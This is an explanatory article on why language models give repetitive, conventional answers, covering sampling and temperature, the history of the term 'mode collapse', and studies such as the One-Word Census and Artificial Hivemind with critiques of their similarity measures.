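# Why language models give conventional answers, and whether prompting can draw out new ideas

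## What a modal answer is

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these assistants for facts, but also for things with no single right answer, such as a joke, a name for a cat, a metaphor about time or a topic for a thesis. A roomful of people would answer such a request in many ways, but a language model given the same request in fifty separate conversations tends to repeat a handful of answers, and models from rival companies often give the same handful.

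The *modal answer* to a question is the one that a model, or a group of models, gives most often. The term comes from statistics, where the mode is the most frequent value in a set. *Mode collapse* happens when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities even though many would be acceptable.

### From probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any stretch of text it computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which *On the Creativity of AI Agents* writes as

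$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is token number $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. No factor exceeds 1, so the product shrinks as the text grows. Any particular paragraph, however trite, is wildly improbable.

A small routine outside the model, called the *sampler*, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. A greedy sampler always takes the most probable token, so its output is consistent and predictable, as the blog post *Making LLMs Better at Creative Writing using Entropy* explains. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 turns up about three times in ten.

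Most systems add a setting called *temperature*, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. In the formula that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, each probability is raised to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_i p(x_i)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that after "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.6, "thief" 0.3 and "loaf" 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls to 0, sampling becomes greedy, meaning it always picks the most likely token. As it rises without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely and the output turns to nonsense. "River" remains the most likely token at every setting in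 between, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. This may be part of why temperature is a poor way to control creativity. Peeperkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that it correlates only very weakly with the creativity of the text, a result that *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a model in stages, and the stages do different things to the probabilities.

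*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and training adjusts it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Given a question, it may answer or may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. All later training is called *post-training*.

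*Instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict text, but on a much smaller set of example requests with good replies. It turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests.

*Preference training* uses judgments of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgments and adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model.

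In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The important change in training comes after instruction tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining and SFT share a loss function, on which a model does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it actually occurs. Preference training and RLVR reward good replies, and that reward doesn't require the model to keep producing the second-best reply.

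### The likeliest wording and the likeliest idea

A language model asked for a metaphor about time will very probably mention a river. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) lists replies from two open model families, OLMo and Tulu, at several sizes and training stages. One version of Tulu wrote "Time is like a river, always flowing, never the same." One version of OLMo described the river "carving canyons in the soul", and another described it eroding moments "until only echoes remain". Rewording the request makes little difference. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of sameness within and between models, Google's Gemma 2 kept using the river when asked to "create", "compose" or "generate" the metaphor.

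Hardly any of these sentences repeats another word for word. The mode is an idea, and an idea's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Suppose a model has a thousand ways of saying that time is a river, each with probability 0.0006, and one way of saying that time is a locksmith, with probability 0.01. The locksmith sentence is more than sixteen times as likely as any single river sentence, yet six answers in ten will call time a river and only one in a hundred will call it a locksmith. A program that compares strings can therefore rate a model's answers as varied even when the model gives every user the same idea. A sentence's low probability is also not evidence that its idea is unusual.

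Nakkiran and colleagues used this sum. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used a function to collapse every response to its meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all counted as one answer. This is easy for a capital city, but for a story somebody has to decide what makes two answers the same, and that decision affects every measurement built on it. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, a test of how many different answers a model can give, count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same under that rule. They trained a classifier to apply it, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs, which is decent but leaves a fair amount of noise.

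*Artificial Hivemind* presented the metaphors about time as falling into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had each response labelled by what it compares time to, and neither the labels nor their own clustering supported that grouping. They also found that time was one of their least diverse topics, so the river metaphor is a clear example of a modal idea, but probably a more extreme one than most.

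The modal answer is often what the user wants, as when someone asks for the capital of France. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when a model reasons through a grade-school mathematics problem many times, its most common final answer is almost always correct, even when that answer is only slightly more common than the others. A fixed reply can also express doubt. If the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, answering "probably" every time serves users better than answering "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) judges variety differently for different tasks. Solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in strategy but should agree in the result, whereas stories should differ in things like plot and setting, not only in wording.

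### The argument that prediction rules out surprise

A popular explanation for the river is that a language model could not have answered otherwise, because it is built to produce the most predictable word. On this view, a model cannot be funny, since a joke works because the listener does not expect the punchline, and it cannot be original for the same reason.

Scholars have also made this argument. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argues that how language models work puts a mathematical ceiling on their creativity, at the boundary between everyday and professional creative work. His university's announcement (University of South Australia, 2025) gives the ceiling as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Assistance Not Usurpation* likewise derives an "insurmountable novelty ceiling" from the premise that models work by "selecting the most probable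 continuation of text".

That premise describes greedy sampling, which is one of several settings. Plain sampling picks less probable continuations as often as their probabilities dictate. The figure of 0.25 comes from scoring a word's effectiveness by its probability $p$ and its novelty by $1-p$, then multiplying the two, since $p(1-p)$ is never greater than 0.25. This scoring assumes that no word can be both unlikely and perfectly apt, but a good punchline is both.

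Pretraining discourages a model from being overconfident in a cliché. For each token, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose people finish "Time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "loaf" 10%. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of about 1.3 bits, while one that assigns 0.98 to "river" and 0.01 to each of the others has an average loss of about 2.7 bits. Under plain sampling at temperature 1, a model that matched its training text perfectly would be exactly as varied as that text and would produce surprising endings as often as they occur there.

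Real models appear to come close to this. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) reports the temperature at which a range of small and medium-sized models best account for texts in English. The estimates were all near 1, including 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for computer code, as expected if the models have learned how surprising human writing is. Jokes are therefore less predictable than the models' unadjusted probabilities imply, but this hardly prevents models from producing them, since any user can raise the temperature by 0.1.

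Nakkiran and colleagues found similar evidence in more than 650 evaluations of models from several families. Base models that answered without reasoning first were almost always well calibrated, so when 70% of a model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. In one family, they compared the training stages directly and found that the version with DPO was significantly worse calibrated than the base model or the version with SFT alone. Because each question had one right answer, these results are evidence about calibration and only indirect evidence about how much a model's answers vary when many answers are good.

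Wu and Farnia (2026) measured variety directly in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text of three open model families, had the models continue them for two to four tokens, and compared the spread of those continuations with the spread of the originals. Their score can be read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

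| Model family | Training text | Plain sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

Under plain sampling, the models score 8 to 12% lower on variety than their training text, and under greedy choice about a third lower. The scores are best used for comparison, because the measure pools similar openings. Even a greedy sampler, which gives only one continuation per opening, scores in the hundreds. Four-token fragments also reveal little about ideas. Still, the shortfall under plain sampling appears in all three model families, so prediction in practice does lose some variety. The loss is modest, far less than if a model gave everybody the same answer.

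The popular argument holds only for single answers. If most written metaphors about time are rivers, a model faithful to that writing will mostly answer with rivers, and a user who asks once will probably get one. But the thieves and loaves would turn up for the next few users. If they never do, something other than prediction has removed them. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, on Gwern Branwen's website, blames the sameness on developers' priorities, calling it "simply what happens if no one cares or is thinking about it".

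### How mode collapse got its name

The term "mode collapse" came from image generation, where an older type of network often produced only a few different pictures. In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, applied it to a language model in the post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a chatbot forerunner that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the base model gave widely varying responses. The instruction-trained model nearly always said, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question, and it gave many of the tokens in its response a probability above 99%.

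Random numbers gave a cleaner test. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while its successor strongly favoured 97. Janus also tried raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they kept repeating the same non-answer until a nonsense token turned them into gibberish. When Janus edited a reply halfway through, the model often returned to its usual ending. The training had evidently done something more complicated than lower the temperature.

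The post's title originally included the words "due to RLHF". Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction with an apology for spreading the assumption. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and found more collapse in it than in OpenAI's RLHF models. The correction ruled out RLHF as the cause of what Janus had observed, but left the observations themselves intact. "Mode collapse" still names a symptom, and people still attribute it to causes rather freely.

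The loss of variety is also easy to miss. *Generative AI mode collapse*, another page on Branwen's site, observes that post-training often makes the default reply much better, and that the loss shows only when many outputs are compared.

### Three things called novelty

People who call a model's answers unoriginal may mean that it repeats itself, that it answers like every other model, or that it tells a specialist nothing new. The first two are complaints about *diversity*, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes them as intra-model and inter-model. The third is about *novelty*, which strictly means distance from what already exists or is already known. Calling an answer novel in this sense means little without specifying whose knowledge it is compared with.

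A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored 105 models on how unexpected their answers were given the other models' answers, and separately on how many distinct answers each gave across repeated runs. It measured unexpectedness as *surprisal*, the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's probability, so an answer with a probability of one in four scores 2 bits. Meta's Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.51 bits and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 2.29, with overlapping error ranges. But only 19% of Scout's answers across repeated runs were distinct, against 52% of Haiku's, so Scout's answers were unusual among models but repetitive. The opposite is also possible, since a model could rotate evenly through the same ten fruits as every other model.

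An idea can be rare among models without being new to an expert. A model might propose a research idea that no other model proposes and that it never repeats, yet a specialist might recognise it from a paper published thirty years ago. Another model might give everyone the same reply, and that reply might be a discovery. Judging whether an idea is new therefore requires knowledge of the field, not just a count of distinct answers.

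## How often models give the same answers

The easiest way to find out how often models agree is to ask them for a single word, because nobody has to judge whether two different wordings express the same idea. For the October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Each model received nearly every request eight times, each time in a fresh conversation with no other instructions and a requested temperature of 1. This produced 78,348 usable answers.

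When models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", although English speakers know dozens of trees. Hammer made up 95% of the answers for tools, rose 92% for flowers and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. The Sahara's 99% share for deserts is unsurprising because it is far more famous than any other desert, but it is harder to say the same of hammers among tools. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

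One request, "pick a word", named no category. The 105 models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%), and "apple" was second with 44. They gave 122 different words in total.

Parikh tested several mundane explanations for these results. Requiring a one-word answer made little difference in most categories. When Parikh dropped the requirement and took the first answer in each reply, oak still had 95% and rose slipped from 93% to 85%. Only categories of famous names changed much. Picasso led among painters with the one-word requirement, and Vincent van Gogh led without it. The 87 models from the larger developers were clearly more uniform than the other 18, so small, cheap models don't account for most of the agreement. Their most common answers averaged 64% of the total, against 56% for the other 18, and they picked "serendipity" 49% of the time, against 28%.

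A third possible explanation, how common each word is, doesn't fully explain the models' choices. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen among all the answers in a category in proportion to how common each word is in writing, the leading answers would have averaged 12% of the total, but they averaged 63%. This doesn't settle whether models are copying their training text. That depends on how often people write "oak" when naming a tree, which general word counts don't measure.

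When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrots. A user who rejects the first answer and gets a different one has therefore probably received the second most conventional answer.

### Scoring a single model

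Parikh scored each model by the surprisal of its answers, taking the probabilities from the pooled answers of all the other models. For an answer $a$ in one category, the formula is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers, including any that only the model under test gave. The added 1 stops an answer that no other model gave from having infinite surprisal.

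Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers for trees, 790 of them oak, and there were ten distinct trees in all. Answering "oak" scores about 0.09 bits, while a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7. A model's overall score is the average score of all its answers across categories. Each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers that differ from the top answer | Answers no other model gave | Distinct answers per run |
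|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 32% | 62% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 61% | 16% | 71% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 8% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 0% | 15% |

The table shows a selection of the 105 models. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, has the highest score overall, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest. The 53 models from the large American developers average 1.54 bits and the 27 from Chinese developers average 1.59, so conformity looks much the same in both countries. Models ranked next to each other have overlapping error ranges, so only the larger differences in score are meaningful.

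A high score can partly reflect wrong answers. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave, and 15 were valid members of their category, such as pectolite for a mineral. Most of the rest weren't, including "barometer" as a type of weather. A model can also score highly by sampling widely rather than by having unusual favourites. When Parikh repeated the requests at temperature 0, WizardLM-2, an open model that had scored 3.04 bits, dropped to 0.94, below every other model. Its first choices were entirely conventional, and its variety had come from random sampling. Claude Fable 5, which scored 1.76, instead had consistent unusual favourites, naming gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs.

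The repeat at temperature 0 is seriously limited because 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Parikh therefore also calculated scores using only each model's most frequent answer per category, which removes most of the effect of wide sampling. The ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90), with Phi-4 still first and Opus 4.5 still last. The scores describe the models as companies serve them, including default reasoning settings, which tend to make answers more conventional.

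### Models compared with people

The models' 95% rate of answering "oak" is interesting only if people give that answer less often. Psychologists have long collected *category norms*, which record what people say when asked for members of a category. Parikh could match 20 of the 96 categories to norms that James Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004.

In 18 of the 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's first answers. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of people named, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. The two exceptions to the higher concentration were occupations, which was a near tie, and countries.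 Among people, 66% named the United States, which is unsurprising because they were American students. The models named it twice in 820 answers.

The two procedures differ in ways that weaken the comparison:

- The students listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first one on each list. The models gave one word and stopped.
- Each student counts once, whereas each model counts eight times, so the model figure mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models.
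- Wording matters a great deal. Asked for "a gemstone", models said diamond 30% of the time, but for "a precious stone", the wording in the norms, they said it 88% of the time. Parikh reran six categories with the original wording, though only on 44 models.
- The 20 shared categories lean towards those with an obvious leading member. Across all 96, the median top answer took 58%, not 69%.
- The students were American undergraduates of about 2004. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, so this difference may well make the gap look too small.

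To address the second problem, Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories for which the norms include the full spread of human answers. This widened the gap between models and people. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The *effective number* of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

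Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of those 14 categories, so the models aren't simply exaggerating whatever people say most. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

The gap seems too large for the mismatched procedures to explain, at least for one-word answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025) also found a gap on a different kind of task. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, they gave a group of models standard tests of creative thinking and compared the answers with people's. The models did well individually, but as a group they gave a narrower range of answers than the people did. Wenger and Kenett caution that a few tests don't prove that models give uniform answers whenever they are asked to be creative. They also measured only how similar the answers were in meaning, and not, for example, how many different kinds of answer each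 model could produce.

### Longer answers

*Infinity-Chat*, the collection of requests used in *Artificial Hivemind*, is much closer to ordinary chatbot use than requests for one word, which people rarely make. Liwei Jiang and colleagues used a language model to pick out, from people's real conversations with chatbots, 26,070 queries that allow many good answers. Of these, 58% ask for creative content, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where Jiang is a doctoral student.

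On a subset of 100 queries, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per query from each model, again at a temperature of 1. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Exact matches are no use for whole paragraphs, so they used *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Embedding similarity* is usually the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

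$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For 79% of the pairs of model and query, the average similarity among the model's 50 responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to a query and picked out the 50 most alike. Those 50 came from about eight different models on average, often from different companies.

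The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Co-author Yulia Tsvetkov told the Allen School that the convergence raised concerns about "groupthink in AI systems" and correlated errors.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Similarity scores have no natural scale. Whether a score of 0.8 shows that models think alike depends on what two really different answers would score, which has to be measured. Schaeffer and colleagues centred their September 2026 critique on this point.

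The original comparison was with pairs of responses to different queries, such as one that introduces an invented religion and one that explains what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs and got a median similarity of about 0.11. A score of 0.8 is far higher, which shows that models stay on topic but not that their answers are nearly identical. Any two sensible answers to the same query, from people or machines, would score well above 0.11 because they share a topic, much of their vocabulary, and usually a similar length and tone.

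A better baseline is the similarity of two answers to the *same* query that express different ideas. For example, one response calls time a river and another calls it a thief who steals hours. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original responses of 43 models and estimated this baseline in two ways. For 50 queries, they grouped the responses with a clustering algorithm and compared responses from different groups. For 15 queries, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 responses per query and label the main idea of each, and they compared responses with different labels. The median similarities were 0.72 and 0.70, respectively.

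So most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 doesn't come from models having the same idea. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on the method, and more than half were above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well similarity predicts whether two responses share an idea. A random same-idea pair had a higher similarity than a random different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

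Even against the better baseline, quite a lot of real repetition remains. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 61.2% of its response pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampler meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. If 32% of different-idea pairs are above 0.8, then at least 43% of all pairs must share an idea, even assuming that every same-idea pair clears the threshold. With the 20% baseline, the figure is about 51%. These numbers are rough because the two sets of responses don't match exactly.

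The stricter baseline comes from models' answers. If all models share a style, that style makes even answers with different ideas more similar, which raises the baseline and hides the style's effect. Only human answers to the same queries could show how much of the similarity comes from a shared style. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers in a small online pilot with paid participants, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

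The count of eight models has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues noted that if each model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 of the closest responses would come from a single model. They gave no figure for the opposite case. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is somewhat nearer to one than to 22, but it is hard to say more without knowing what 25 varied human writers would produce.

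### One river

The best-known figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is a scatter plot of models' metaphors about time. The paper's first version reported that these responses "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weaving.

Reducing an embedding from hundreds of dimensions to two for a scatter plot discards most of its information. On the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, the two plotted dimensions account for only 18 to 19% of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three kinds of clustering on fuller versions of the embeddings and, at their main settings, found from 4 to 44 clusters. With deliberately coarse settings, some of the methods did find two. The number of clusters therefore reflects the choice of method and settings more than the metaphors in the responses.

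Labels are more informative because a reader can check them against the text. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record everything that each response compares time to. In the original responses, 90.2% mention a river. The next most common comparisons are a thief (4.5%) and weaving (3.3%). Of the 750 new responses they collected from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% mention a river and 13.6% mention weaving. An instance of the model that saw only the text labelled 200 responses again, and in 198 cases it agreed with the first labels on whether a river was present.

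The responses therefore consist of one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, including glaciers, candles and pickpockets. Many of the rare ones come from five of the 15 models, which tend to list several metaphors instead of giving one. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, compared with 2 for two equally popular clusters. In this example, the corrected description makes the models look more uniform than the original did.

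Most other topics drew more varied metaphors. In a separate set of labels covering 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature and 24% of those about beauty. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many would do so today if asked, so models that mostly use this metaphor could be less varied than human writers or fairly similar to them.

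### What the revised paper changed

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* on 6 October 2026, within weeks of the critique, that states three claims less strongly.

| Subject | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | The responses form "just two primary clusters" | They form "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Pairs of responses to different queries | The reference point for judging similarity | "Not a matched baseline" |
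| Remedies | More general solutions "are needed at the model training level" | Training is "another crucial component" |

The third change concerns whether prompts and samplers can restore variety or whether only retraining can. The first version tested only one sampler, and that sampler's failure couldn't show that every other remedy short of retraining would fail too.

The main claim has hardly changed. The abstract still describes a "pronounced" hivemind effect in which different models give "strikingly similar outputs". The paper still gives only the lower reference point for the count of eight models, and its discussion of limitations still mentions a "river/weaver" dichotomy that the labels don't support. That discussion does include the caveat that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

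### How well embeddings match human judgment

Schaeffer and colleagues asked for similarity scores to be tested against human readers' judgments. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in November, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses to Infinity-Chat queries, with three ratings per pair. They rated overall similarity first, and later rated similarity separately for meaning and for form, which is how a response is written, including its length and layout.

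Embedding similarity correlated moderately with readers' ratings for meaning (0.417). Its correlation with their ratings for form was 0.140, too small to distinguish from zero with 90 pairs of responses. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, above the 0.8 threshold, but readers gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

Qiu and colleagues got better results from the same embedding model by embedding each sentence separately instead of turning each response into one vector. They then checked how well each sentence in one response matched a sentence in the other. This raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. A single vector seems to capture mostly the topic of a response, which two answers to the same query share anyway, while matching sentences brings out what each response claims.

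Embeddings can also overstate how distinctive a model is. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census*, an embedding measure ranked Baidu's ernie-4.5 as the most distinctive model. Parikh looked at its answers and found that they differed in wordiness and formatting. When the model had to answer in one word, it was more conventional than most. This conflicts slightly with the finding that embeddings barely reflect form. Perhaps formatting affects the score only when it is extreme.

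Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 queries. They calculated how different two responses are when they come from one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), from two models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and from a random draw across all models and queries ($D_{\text{random}}$), and combined these into a single score:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

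A score of 1 means that two models differ no more from each other than one model differs from itself, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs do. Embedding similarity gave 0.905, the highest of 25 measures. Sentence matching gave 0.805, one measure of shared wording 0.341, and stock opening phrases 0.115. On this evidence, models make similar points in different words and have their own habits for starting and ending a reply.

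The ordering of those measures is more trustworthy than the 0.905 itself. Almost all random pairs answer different queries, so the score depends on the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Without that comparison, the average embedding distance is 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models. Responses from two different models are thus about 74% further apart on average than two responses from the same model, a much less alarming description of the same data. Qiu and colleagues treat the score as a ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

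### Whether models are becoming more alike

How often models appear to give the same answers also depends on the measure used. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared models released over three years, using 100 Infinity-Chat queries and a standard creativity test that asks for alternative uses of everyday objects. The variety of the models' output, measured by embedding similarity, fell significantly over time.

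Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell 10% when measured by embedding similarity, but rose 9.6% when measured by sentence matching, which agrees better with human readers. Models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the gap between them changed significantly. Some of that is trivial, since the largest increase, 169%, was in the phrases models use to close a reply. The change within each model was more consistent, with models repeating themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models differed in size from year to year, so it isn't clear that newer training methods are responsible.

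Exact counts give no clear overall trend either. Across 58 models from six large developers, *The One-Word Census* shows surprisal falling a little with each release (a rank correlation of −0.27). But release order mixes small, fast models with flagships, and when Parikh compared like with like the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The developers simply differ:

- Google's Gemini models became steadily more conventional, from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI's GPT, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen models also declined.
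- Anthropic's Claude models fell from 2.29 bits to the panel's minimum of 1.00 with Opus 4.5. Some later ones then went back up, including Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, while others, such as Fable 5.1 at 1.30, stayed low.
- DeepSeek's models jumped about. V3-0324 scored 1.61 and v3.2 scored 3.23, and the two V4 models came back to between 1.8 and 1.9.

DeepSeek's score doubled between v3-0324 and v3.2, which descend from the same base model, so later training alone caused the change. A developer's choices can therefore change how conventional a model is within a single generation, whether or not the developer intended it.

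### Which measurements are sound

Exact counts of short answers are the strongest evidence that models agree. Identifying a match requires no judgment, the result held up when Parikh changed the panel and dropped the one-word instruction, and the counts can be compared, though imperfectly, with human answers. However, the census covers only single words in English, such as the name of a tree, so its results may not extend to tasks like writing a story.

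For longer answers, the best way so far to measure agreement is to label the idea in each response. The percentages depend on how finely the labeller divides ideas. Counting oceans and tides as rivers would show even more agreement, but rivers would still be the majority under any plausible division. Sentence matching is also promising, but the evidence that it works better than ordinary embedding similarity comes from 90 pairs of responses.

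Average embedding similarity is still usable for comparing groups that answer the same prompts, as when Wenger and Kenett compared models with people. As an absolute score it is close to meaningless, and without a baseline, a statement that models "converge above 0.8" shouldn't persuade anyone. The two clusters were a mistake. The count of eight models may be informative, but someone would first have to work out what to expect from writers who really think differently.

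None of this work on Infinity-Chat measures how much more similar models' answers are than people's on everyday requests, such as a cover letter or a bedtime story. One practical obstacle is that people paid online for original answers may well submit a language model's instead.

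## What pretraining and instruction tuning contribute

Most companies release only the finished chat model, and nobody can tell from it which stage of training made its answers repetitive. A few developers also publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo and Tulu models, so researchers can give every version the same prompt and see after which stage the answers become less varied.

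For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh sent the 96 one-word requests to the checkpoints of three such models, 20 times each, and scored the answers against those of the 105 models in the main panel. Each cell below gives the average surprisal, followed by the share of answers that match the panel's most common one.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits, 23% | 2.44 bits, 54% | 2.18 bits, 58% | 2.15 bits, 57% |
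| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 bits, 25% | 3.74 bits, 37% | 3.36 bits, 43% | 3.26 bits, 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.69 bits, 5% | 5.62 bits, 22% | 5.75 bits, 19% | 5.92 bits, 18% |

In all three models, answers move most towards the conventional one during instruction tuning (SFT). The later stages change little, and in Tulu they move the answers slightly away from the panel's. The measured effect of instruction tuning is exaggerated, though, because a base model often doesn't answer the request. Some of its "answers" are stray words that no chat model would give, and these score as very unconventional, so part of the drop in score comes from the model learning to answer.

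In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Alexandrine Fortier, Hazel Chen and Peter West found a similar pattern in longer replies. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 Infinity-Chat queries at each training stage after the base model. In two OLMo 3 models, the average similarity among replies was 0.79 and 0.81 after SFT and rose only to 0.83 and 0.84 by the end of training. The queries with the most uniform replies after SFT nearly always had the most uniform replies later.

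They conclude that replies have already converged after SFT, which fits OLMo better than Tulu. For two Tulu models, the average similarity between replies was 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT, then rose to 0.80 and 0.82 with DPO. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average of about 0.7 between answers that express *different* ideas, though on other models, so the Tulu models may not have been repeating many ideas after SFT. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which need special prompts, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT caused.

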